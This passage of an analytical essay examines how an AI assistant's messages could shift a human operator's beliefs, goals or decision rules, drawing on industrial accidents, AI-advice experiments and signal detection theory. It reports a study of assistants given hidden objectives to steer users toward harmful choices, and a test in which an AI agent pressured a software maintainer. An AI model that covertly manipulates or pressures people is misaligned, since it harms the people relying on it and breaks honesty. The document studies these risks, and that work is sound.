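The change lasted at least until Thiokol had made the decision and faxed it to NASA. Lund testified that he realised only several days later how completely their position had changed. A person who has accepted a false temperature reading can discover the mistake by looking at another thermometer, but Lund had no similar way to check the standard of proof he was using.

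The senior NASA officials who approved the launch had a much simpler problem, a flawed process model. They didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this "bad communication" explanation has dominated discussion of the accident. It explains the senior officials' decision well, but it doesn't explain Lund's, because he was present when Thiokol advised against the launch.

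### Supplying a rule of thumb

A rule of thumb connects one cue to one action. Suppose the assistant writes, "If the pressure is steady, keep running." The rule is dangerous in this reactor because the temperature can pass its limit before the pressure changes. The operator may know this, but an operator who is used to the rule can still check the pressure and keep running without considering the temperature.

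Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose work Leveson builds on, provided a way to explain this in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He distinguished three levels of human behaviour:

- Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised, and needs little conscious attention. An experienced driver keeps a car in its lane this way.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a familiar situation. An operator hears a certain alarm and closes a certain valve.
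- Knowledge-based behaviour is what people fall back on when the situation is unfamiliar and they have no rule for it. They have to decide what they want, use a mental model to predict what each action would do, and choose.

STPA's basic picture of a controller, who consults a process model and then selects an action, fits the knowledge-based level best. An operator at that level who saw a high temperature and a steady pressure would have to think about how they are related, and would probably trip the reactor. At the rule-based level, the steady pressure is what Rasmussen calls a sign, which triggers the rule without the operator having to think about what the pressure means for the reactor.

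The rule uses only one part of the operator's process model, the pressure reading, which the operator has to notice is steady. Everything else the operator knows about the reactor, including its temperature, can be correct and still have no effect on what the operator does. An extra temperature display wouldn't help much unless it got the operator to stop following the rule and think.

Rasmussen also observed that people following rules often don't state a goal to themselves, because the goal is implicit in the rule. "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" makes sense for somebody who thinks an unnecessary trip is about as bad as a late one. But an operator can adopt the rule without considering that trade-off, and might reject it if the assistant spelled it out. The line between goal-changing and rule-changing messages is therefore less sharp than it looks, since this message counts as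 rule-changing only because of its wording.

A rule of thumb may well outlast the other changes. If it appears to work, the operator has no reason to reconsider it. The rule about pressure, for example, would appear to work every night the reactor stayed cool. With enough practice, the rule may become so automatic that the operator forgets where it came from. This is a guess based on how habits generally form, since the accident reports don't measure it.

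Rules of thumb can be good, and a message can also do harm by persuading people to abandon one that would have protected them. Thiokol's engineers wanted to follow such a rule, which was not to launch at a temperature colder than any previous flight's. They could apply it without a complete theory of how cold O-rings behave, which they didn't have. Mulloy told the Commission that he may have objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said that with the rule in force, they might have had to wait until April.

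### Changing what people check, and when they stop

The assistant might write, "Once the feed is steady, you can stop watching the temperature." When the operator reads this, the reactor is cool and the operator knows it. The message changes whether the operator keeps checking the temperature. An hour later the reactor may be too hot, but the operator will still believe it's cool because it was cool when they last checked.

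This route therefore leaves the operator's beliefs about the process unchanged only at first. By the time of the accident, the operator has a false belief, which an analyst could fairly record as a flawed process model. But the belief is false because the operator stopped looking at the display, which was correct throughout. A message that lasts only a few minutes can have this effect if the temperature rises during those minutes.

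On the Herald of Free Enterprise, the assistant bosun was supposed to close the bow doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was responsible for making sure they were closed. He left the car deck for the bridge while they were still open, after seeing someone he took for the assistant bosun going to close them. Sheen asked why the officer in charge of loading couldn't stay until the doors were shut, which would have taken less than three minutes, and answered that officers always felt under pressure to leave the berth as soon as loading was complete.

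The priorities in the memo probably caused harm at this point. An officer who felt that pressure could decide he had checked enough without believing that open doors were safe. This explanation is debatable, because the chief officer also made an ordinary mistake about who was walking across the deck. If he had known that the assistant bosun was in bed, he would surely have stayed, whatever the operations manager wanted.

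The company's standing orders made matters worse by telling the master to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. He couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator lights to show their position. When he heard nothing, he followed the rule and sailed. The cue for this rule of thumb was silence, and the rule produced a false belief as well as an action. An assistant could give the reactor operator the same kind of rule by writing, "If I haven't flagged anything, assume the reactor is fine."

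### Naming the action

The instruction "Do not trip" should affect the operator's decisions for less time than any of the other messages, because it changes only one action. The operator may obey it out of habit, from fear of the consequences, or on the assumption that whoever gave the instruction knows best.

Two such instructions conflicted on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) found that the air traffic controller in Zurich had noticed the danger too late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then told them to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew were also descending, because their own TCAS had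 told them to.

The Tupolev's crew knew they had conflicting instructions. On the cockpit recording, one of them says that TCAS is calling for a climb, another answers that the controller is guiding them down, and somebody asks, "Descend?" According to David Learmount of FlightGlobal, the crew had started down within seven seconds of the controller's first call. He suggests that the controller may have confirmed their decision by repeating the instruction seven seconds after the TCAS advisory. A second message can apparently keep an operator following the first one, even if it gives no new reason to do so.

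The Boeing's crew were right to obey TCAS. BFU found that they switched off the autopilot about two seconds after it told them to descend. They had no time to work out where both aircraft would be in half a minute. Rule-based behaviour is most useful in situations like this, which is why the designers of TCAS wanted pilots to obey it without argument. According to the BFU report, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's philosophy provides "only one procedure" after such an advisory, which is to follow it.

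The Tupolev's crew should have had that rule too, but the BFU found the regulations and instructions on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* traces these problems to ambiguous international regulations, which national authorities and equipment manufacturers had interpreted differently.

There are at least two ways to classify what happened in the Tupolev. The controller's instruction was an unsafe control input, because it came too late to keep the aircraft safely apart and led the crew into the Boeing's path. The crew's control algorithm was also inadequate, because they had no clear rule for choosing between a controller and TCAS. Both classifications are fair, since fixing either problem might have saved the aircraft.

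The crew's beliefs may also have mattered. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the controller added "I have crossing traffic", which is a fact and not an instruction. The crew could reasonably have inferred that he could see both aircraft and had chosen the safe direction. They could not tell from either instruction that the Boeing was descending, and would presumably have climbed if they had known. This case is therefore weaker evidence than Challenger that people can choose badly when they have the relevant facts, but it does show that people who know they have two opposed instructions may still follow the wrong one.

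### A false explanation for a true reading

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, a message worked mainly by changing what people believed. On 20 April 2010, the crew was testing whether the cement at the bottom of a well had sealed it. The crew lowers the pressure in the well, and if the seal is good, the pressure stays down. Instead, the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling says that only oil and gas leaking into the well could have caused this. The well blew out that night, and eleven people died.

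The people in charge saw the reading, and it worried them. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a supervisor for the rig's owner, Transocean, told them the reading came from a "bladder effect". Heavy fluid above a closed rubber seal was supposedly pressing on the seal and raising the pressure in the well below. He added, "Bob and Don, this happens all the time." Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have gone away when the crew bled the pipes.

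Anderson's explanation gave people a false account of what the number meant. It contained no request to accept more risk or put the schedule first. Robert Kaluza, one of BP's two managers on the rig, later said he had reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. If somebody had convinced him that it wasn't, he would have had an obvious reason to treat the test as a failure. An operator who decides to finish the batch while knowing that the reactor is too hot has no similar mistaken belief to correct.

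The evidence for this account is seriously incomplete because Anderson and the other Transocean workers most closely involved died. The account comes from BP's witnesses, whose employer had an interest in blaming Transocean, and Transocean disputes it. The *Chief Counsel's Report* notes that the three witnesses agree with each other and that its investigators had found no evidence contradicting them.

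Even here, the false belief explains only part of the decision. Don Vidrine, BP's other manager, kept discussing the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny, and he had them repeat the test on a second pipe, the kill line. Both pipes led into the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure, but the kill line showed no pressure or flow for 30 minutes. According to the court opinion quoted in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, the managers then declared the test a success, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi.

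The bladder effect gave the crew a reason to discount the drill pipe reading, but they also changed which reading decided the test. If crews are only taught that the bladder effect is a myth, the next crew can still repeat a failed test on another pipe and accept the result it prefers. A rule that the test must pass on both pipes would have stopped this crew even if everyone had believed Anderson.

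## What do experiments with AI advice show?

Nobody can now find out exactly what Robert Lund believed about the O-rings when he changed his mind. In an experiment, though, researchers could give all participants the same facts, send some of them a message that changes a goal or decision rule, ask everyone what they believe about the situation, and then see what they choose. If both groups held the same beliefs but chose differently, a change in beliefs couldn't explain the difference.

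Since 2021, researchers have tested AI advice on tens of thousands of people, and it has often changed their decisions. But the researchers usually recorded people's choices without separately asking what they believed the facts were. Some of the tasks are still informative, because false beliefs could explain little of the change in people's decisions.

### Tips in a virtual kitchen

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, had a computer write rules of thumb for people playing a game. The player manages three virtual workers, a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef chops and cooks quickly but is slow at plating, and the server is the reverse. Players learn this only by playing. When the only job available is one that a free worker is bad at, the player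 has to decide whether to assign it or leave the worker idle until a more suitable job comes up.

Bastani and colleagues model a player as a policy, which gives an action for every state of the game. A tip is an exception to the policy that tells the player to take a particular action when a certain condition holds and otherwise play as before. To find a good tip, their software calculates Q(s, a), the total reward a player could expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing perfectly afterwards. For each possible tip, it then goes through records of earlier players' games, substitutes the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and adds up the Q values. It selects the tip with the highest total. In STPA's terms, such a tip changes the control algorithm and contains no new information about the state of the kitchen.

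The researchers recruited players online and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got no tip, and the second got the software's tip. The third got the tip that earlier players had recommended most often, and the fourth got a tip from a simpler program that looked for the most common differences between human play and perfect play. In one version of the experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the other, 1,011 people played two rounds with all three workers and then four without the chef.

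Losing the chef made the game much harder. The software's tip for this situation was "Server should cook twice", which sounds wrong because the server cooks slowly. But 19% of the players who saw it played the last round perfectly, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The gain was smaller with a full kitchen, where 35% played the last round perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

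One tip from the simpler program, "Sous-chef should plate twice," made players who had lost the chef do worse than players who got no tip. The tip was correct in the sense that a perfect player does exactly this. But the bottleneck was the cooking, and plating comes at the end, when it's too late to save much time. A plant that checked its assistant's messages only for accuracy could let a tip like this through.

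Bastani and colleagues asked players for comments after the game but didn't measure what they believed about the workers' speeds. One player wrote that the tip had made them get the server to cook more "even if that was not his obvious strength". This player apparently followed the new rule while still believing, correctly, that the server was slow at cooking. Another called the tip unnecessary because the server took so much longer to cook. These few selected comments don't prove much, but they suggest that a person can accept or refuse a rule without changing their mind about the facts.

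Many players didn't follow the software's tip at first. The rate at which they followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, and some said they had tried it only after their own approach failed. They followed the earlier players' tip, "Server should cook once", more readily, although it was wrong. However, that tip may have had little effect, because players who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often. The result is therefore weak evidence that a bad rule that sounds sensible will spread faster than a good rule that sounds odd.

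### Teaching people where to look

Other researchers have used AI to change how people gather information before they decide. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, had participants move a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Each location hides a gain or a loss, which the participant must pay $1 to see. These gains and losses are at most $4 in the first step, but $24 or $48 in the last. The best strategy is to look at the locations on the edge first and, if one holds a gain of $48, to move there without paying to see the locations along the way.

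The clicks record what participants looked at and in what order, so the researchers could observe how participants decided separately from where they moved. An automated tutor gave one group feedback on their clicks. After a poor click, it made them wait and highlighted the locations they should have looked at. Another group got feedback only on their moves, and a third got none. The first experiment had about 150 participants.

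In a later test without feedback, the tutored group looked at the far end first on 97.7% of trials, compared with 66.1% for people who had practised without feedback and 64.5% for those who had received feedback on their moves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the three groups scored 94.4, 77.0 and 73.5 respectively. In a statistical analysis, the change in where people looked first accounted for all of the tutor's benefit. The tutored group also did better on a harder planning task, even a day later.

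A similar tutor for choosing between projects, in *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), also changed how people searched. People who used it followed the recommended search strategy more closely than people with no tutor, by 0.58 standard deviations, and scored 0.35 standard deviations higher. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a way to infer from such clicks which strategy a person is using and when it changes, and tests it on data from 164 people who had each solved 30 of these problems.

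The clicks come close to measuring beliefs, since they show exactly which amounts a participant had seen before moving. But they also show that the groups had different information. A participant who looks at the far end of the web first will know different things about it from one who starts in the middle. Similarly, the operator who stops watching the temperature will know different things from one who keeps watching it.

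The tutor may also have taught people the fact that the largest gains and losses are at the edge. A later experiment by Callaway and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They separated the tutor's information from its unpleasant delays and found that the delays were especially important. An assistant that can only send text can't punish an operator with delays, so it might have more trouble teaching a rule this way.

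### Advice about right and wrong

In the studies of moral advice, everyone reads the same short description of a situation, which leaves no doubt about the facts. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, somebody can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it.

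In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one version of the dilemma and one of these answers, and asked for the participant's own judgement. They attributed half of the answers to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed moral advisor.

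Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice when the advice favoured it (z = 5.37 for ChatGPT's advice in the bridge version and 3.76 in the switch version, both far beyond chance). In the bridge version, the advice determined which view the majority held. Telling people the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. If operators are similar, asking them after a shift whether the assistant changed their priorities won't be very informative, even if they answer honestly.

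The experiment had two weaknesses. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment shows how judgements differed between people given opposite advice, but not how much either piece of advice changed people's judgements. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, those who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had paid less attention might have been less affected.

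Later studies mostly agree that AI moral advice affects people's judgements:

- The same three researchers found in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) that the advice worked even when ChatGPT gave no argument for it.
- Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found language models as persuasive as human advisers on everyday dilemmas, although participants rated the humans as more trustworthy.
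- In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants also trusted AI advisers less than human ones but tended to move towards the AI's advice anyway.
- According to *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterarguments. Nobody in that study read counterarguments from a human, so the arguments themselves may have been responsible, whoever or whatever wrote them.

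It is less clear that people's values changed. In one experiment, Landes and colleagues had a model defend its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Someone who accepts a recommendation without a reason may just be trusting the adviser. For the reactor operator, that would be more like obeying "Do not trip" than deciding that the batch matters more.

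*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) has better evidence of a change in values, because it reports people's general moral leanings and not just their verdict on one case. One experiment had 274 participants. Some talked to a model instructed to follow deontological principles, which judge an action by rules such as the one against killing. Others talked to a model instructed to follow utilitarian principles, which judge an action by its consequences, and a control group talked to neither. The deontological model raised people's deontological leaning by 0.77 standard deviations relative to the control group and lowered their utilitarian leaning by 0.75. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian leaning by 0.67 and had no detectable effect on deontological leaning.

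These studies come closer to the reactor problem than most because the dilemmas state all the facts, so the adviser can't misreport them. But participants may not have believed those facts. It's hard to believe that pushing a stranger off a bridge would reliably stop a trolley, and advice in favour of pushing might make it seem more likely to work. Krügel and colleagues didn't ask participants about this.

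*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on arguably the two best-known ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If the same happened with an assistant in a plant, a routine software update could change the priorities it recommends without anyone at the plant deciding to change them.

### Assistants with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an assistant that, unlike ChatGPT in the trolley problem experiment, is set up to promote a particular outcome without the user knowing. Each of the 233 participants read about a hypothetical person with stated needs, such as someone choosing a fitness tracker on a budget, and rated four options. One option suited the person and the other three were harmful in different ways. The participant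 then talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

The researchers built all three assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was neutral, with instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden objective of steering the user towards one of the harmful options, and the third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. Some participants dealt with purchases and others with emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend.

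In the purchasing scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives the neutral figure as 35.8%, which is still much lower than the other two.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding the list of techniques to the hidden objective therefore made little difference. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

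Sabour and colleagues measured preferences and confidence but not beliefs about the products, so it's unclear whether a change in ratings reflected a false belief or a different priority. One of the harmful purchases was a product that didn't exist, and a participant who chose it had probably come to believe that the offer was genuine. Another had more features than the participant needed and cost more than their budget, so choosing it may mean that they now cared less about the budget. A third was cheap at first but had subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. A participant who chose it might have overlooked the fees, or might have known about them and cared more about the initial price.

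The researchers classified the third assistant's techniques. In the purchasing scenarios, 29.8% of its responses tried to make the user feel good, 23.1% used diversion, and only 3.9% used fabricated information. The assistant could still have created false beliefs without fabricating anything, for instance by steering the conversation away from the subscription fees.

### Getting people to act

All of these choices were hypothetical or part of a game. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion with small amounts of real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group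 chatted with an AI about something neutral. The analysis covered 2,888 people.

On average, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p over the control group and the AI raised them by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). This is strong evidence that text from an AI can change what people do, but we can learn little from it about messages that change goals. The researchers had instructed the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is mainly an attempt to change beliefs, and they didn't separately measure what people believed a donation would do. Donors may have cared about children as much as before but come to think that their 50p would help more.

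The same paper's experiments on political opinions also suggest that much of the effect came from information. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54. When it was restricted to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A plant could reduce the AI's advantage by limiting it to short messages, but this wouldn't remove the risk, because the coached debaters, whom the restricted AI matched, still shifted opinions by 9.7 points out of 100.

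Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also tested real behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Conversations with an AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. An operator's stated opinion of the assistant's advice may therefore be a poor guide to what the operator will do.

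People can also resist pressure from an AI. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did separate beliefs from values in *Who's in Charge?*, but they studied records of conversations and ran no experiment on users. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the conversation could leave the user worse at understanding or directing their own life.

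Sharma and colleagues illustrate their three categories of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In a distortion of reality, an AI convinces the person that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. In a distortion of value judgement, the AI doesn't misrepresent the facts but pressures the person into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. In a distortion of action, the person understands the facts and values the forest, but asks the AI to write a public comment, which then fails to express their position.

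| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

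The first two categories roughly match belief-changing and goal-changing messages. The third mostly covers an AI making decisions or writing things on the user's behalf, but the reactor assistant can't operate the reactor for the user. No category covers rules of thumb, so an assistant that taught a user to wait for a second alarm would be hard to place.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ratings of a test set. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a mild rating and a moderate one as agreement. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

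The zero for value judgements may be an undercount. The researchers looked in the conversation for evidence that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false claim or regretting a message the AI had written. A false claim can also be checked against the facts, but a changed priority usually leaves no evidence unless the user later disowns it, and a user who has fully accepted the new priority has no reason to do so. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably lower bounds.

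Their ratings of value judgements also depend heavily on how often users ask the AI to judge for them, so a single unrequested remark that finishing the batch comes first tonight would probably score low, even if the operator followed it. Their standard is whether a judgement is true to the user's own values, not whether it is safe. An operator who has always cared more about production than safety could follow the assistant's advice, stay true to those values, and still let the reactor overheat.

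The distribution of cases is also a poor guide to how common distortion would be in control rooms. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Technical work may be safer, or people may just discuss their values less openly while doing it. The initial screening also removed purely technical conversations, so it might well have excluded an operator's exchanges about a reactor.

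In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. High operator satisfaction therefore wouldn't show that an assistant was harmless.

### From volunteers to control rooms

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary people doing an unfamiliar task online. A reactor operator has training, written procedures, colleagues and knowledge of what an overheated reactor can do, all of which could make the operator harder to influence. But an operator is also busy, may have learned to rely on the assistant, and might reasonably assume that the plant approved its advice.

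*Robots in the moral loop* is closer to professional work. This field study compared a robot adviser with a human one on ethical decisions in a military setting. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. These answers are only mildly reassuring, because participants in other studies also distrusted AI advice and moved towards it anyway, and Krügel and colleagues' participants thought they had reached their judgements by themselves.

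The stakes were also low. Players in the kitchen could lose part of a bonus, and donors could lose £1. Nobody had to decide within a few minutes whether to shut down expensive equipment, knowing that a manager would probably ask about it in the morning. Time pressure might make operators more likely to apply the last rule they read, or it might make them rely on their training. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

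Long exposure is another gap in the evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026 and found that most of the effect of a conversation had gone. Among the people who answered, the AI had originally shifted political opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. But an operator would read the assistant's messages on every shift. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

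The kitchen players got quick feedback because a poor tip slowed them down in the same round, but an operator using a bad rule gets no such warning while the reactor stays cool.

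## Can an operator's choices show whether beliefs or goals changed?

Most of the experiments on AI advice recorded what people chose but didn't establish what they believed. This gap matters because choices alone can't show whether a message changed someone's beliefs or goals. An analyst could see from the reactor's logs when the operator tripped it and when they didn't, but couldn't tell which of the two the assistant had changed. A numerical example shows why.

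### One decision, three explanations

Suppose the chance of a runaway tonight is 0.10 if the operator leaves the reactor running. A runaway causes a loss of 20 and a trip causes a loss of 1, in a unit that covers injuries, equipment and lost production. A real plant would assign a runaway a much larger loss, but small numbers are easier to follow. A trip always prevents the runaway, and leaving the reactor running causes no loss if no runaway follows.

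Leaving it running then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is more than the cost of a trip, so the operator should trip. More generally, the operator should trip whenever the chance of a runaway exceeds 1/20, or 0.05.

If the operator accepts that sensor 4 reads high and the true temperature is normal, the believed chance might fall to 0.02. The expected cost of carrying on is then 0.4, and the operator doesn't trip. If the operator instead accepts that a good shift is one without a trip, the believed chance may stay at 0.10, but a trip might now seem to cost 4. That raises the threshold to 4/20, or 0.20, so the operator again doesn't trip.

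The message "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" has the same result without changing either number. The operator could still state the chance and the costs correctly, but decides by counting alarms instead of using those numbers.

The log shows a hot reactor and no trip in all three cases. Knowing the size of the change wouldn't distinguish them either, because the decision depends only on how 20 times the believed chance compares with the harm the operator assigns to a trip. Dividing the chance by five has the same effect as multiplying that harm by five.

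### Watching the operator for longer

A single night provides very little evidence, so an analyst can learn more from records of many nights. The standard tool for this is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes its use on baggage screeners and on doctors reading mammograms. Like the reactor operator, they must judge noisy evidence, and missing something is much worse than a false alarm.

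The theory treats everything the operator notices on one occasion as a single number, the strength of the evidence for danger. This number varies from one occasion to the next but is higher on average when the reactor really is dangerous. The operator trips when it passes some cut-off. Two measures then describe the operator:

- Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence on dangerous occasions and on safe ones, in standard deviations. At zero, the operator can't tell them apart.
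- The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the operator demands. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, measure it from the neutral point, where the evidence is as likely to come from a dangerous occasion as from a safe one. A positive c means a reluctance to trip.

Both d' and c depend on two proportions. H is the share of dangerous occasions on which the operator trips, and F is the share of safe occasions on which the operator trips. The formulas are d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

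The theory also specifies where the cut-off should be. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the reactor were dangerous than if it were safe. An ideal operator trips when this ratio reaches a value called β:

β = prior odds × payoff ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the reactor is safe, before the operator looks at tonight's evidence. The payoff ratio is the cost of an unnecessary trip divided by the net benefit of a necessary one. A necessary trip saves 20 and costs 1, so the payoff ratio is 1/19. If the operator thinks that one occasion in 20 is dangerous, the prior odds are 19 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the payoff ratio gives a β of 1, so the ideal criterion is neutral.

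Suppose an operator completes many simulator sessions, first without the assistant's messages and then with them. The analyst takes 100 dangerous trials and 100 safe ones from each period.

| | Before the messages | After the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per 100 dangerous trials | 84 | 50 |
| Trips per 100 safe trials | 16 | 2 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1.03 |
| Implied likelihood ratio, β | 1 | 8.2 |

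The last row follows from the two above it, because β = *e*^(c × d'). The operator distinguishes danger from safety about as well as before, but now requires the evidence to favour danger by about eight to one before tripping.

The right remedy depends on which of the two measures has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion has moved, and that finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead. The reactor operator's sensitivity hasn't declined, so a sharper temperature display might do little.

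But the table doesn't show why the criterion moved. The operator may now believe that the odds of danger are an eighth of what they were, which lowers the probability from one occasion in 20 to roughly one in 150. Or the operator may weigh an unnecessary trip eight times as heavily. Halving the odds of danger and weighing unnecessary trips four times as heavily would produce the same shift. The records supply two proportions, which are just enough to calculate d' and c. For a given set of conditions these are, in Landy's words, "all we can estimate", so the records can't show how much of the shift came from beliefs and how much from the weight given to unnecessary trips.

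If the message about sensor 4 leads the operator to subtract ten degrees from every reading, the evidence looks weaker on both safe and dangerous occasions. The operator then trips less often with the same sensitivity, exactly as if the criterion had gone up. If the operator instead ignores sensor 4, and it was a useful sensor, d' will fall. A drop in d' is therefore a good clue that the operator is getting or using worse information, but a steady d' doesn't rule out a change in the operator's beliefs.

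The criterion can also shift without any change in beliefs or costs. Landy mentions that experimenters sometimes move it just by asking people to be conservative about saying yes. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the wording of jury instructions on reasonable doubt affects jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. A message such as "Wait for a second alarm" could shift an operator's criterion the same way.

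The ratio of eight is also uncertain. With one unnecessary trip in the second period instead of two, it would be about 15, and with three it would be about 6. Landy reports that people tend to move their criterion less than the theory recommends, so if a change in beliefs was responsible, it may have been larger than eightfold. The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies equally on safe and dangerous occasions, which nobody can check from a record of trips alone.

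### Why more records don't settle it

Decision theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. How much a person values an outcome may depend on which state of the world is the real one, a problem called state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains it with a well-known case about Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith might be a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having.

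Suppose he thinks the chances are even but would enjoy every dollar half as much if his wife died. A $100 bet on success is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so he prefers to bet on success. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to him will conclude that he thinks success is twice as likely as failure. His bets are consistent, so the observer could not detect the mistake from them. If he would be too devastated to care about money at all, the observer will conclude that he thinks failure is impossible.

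Any set of beliefs and values that explains a person's choices can be converted into another that explains every choice equally well. The conversion multiplies the probability of each state by any positive number chosen for that state, divides the value of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, an operator who comes to think the odds of danger are one-eighth of what they were, and to care eight times as much about what happens in danger, will make the same choices as before.

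An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem by offering the operator a bet on whether the reactor will run away. Somebody who works next to the reactor has little use for winnings paid only if it explodes, so the operator's bets would overstate their confidence that it won't run away. The operator could also bet against a runaway and then trip the reactor to win. Baccelli describes a similar case of an archer who has bet on missing the target.

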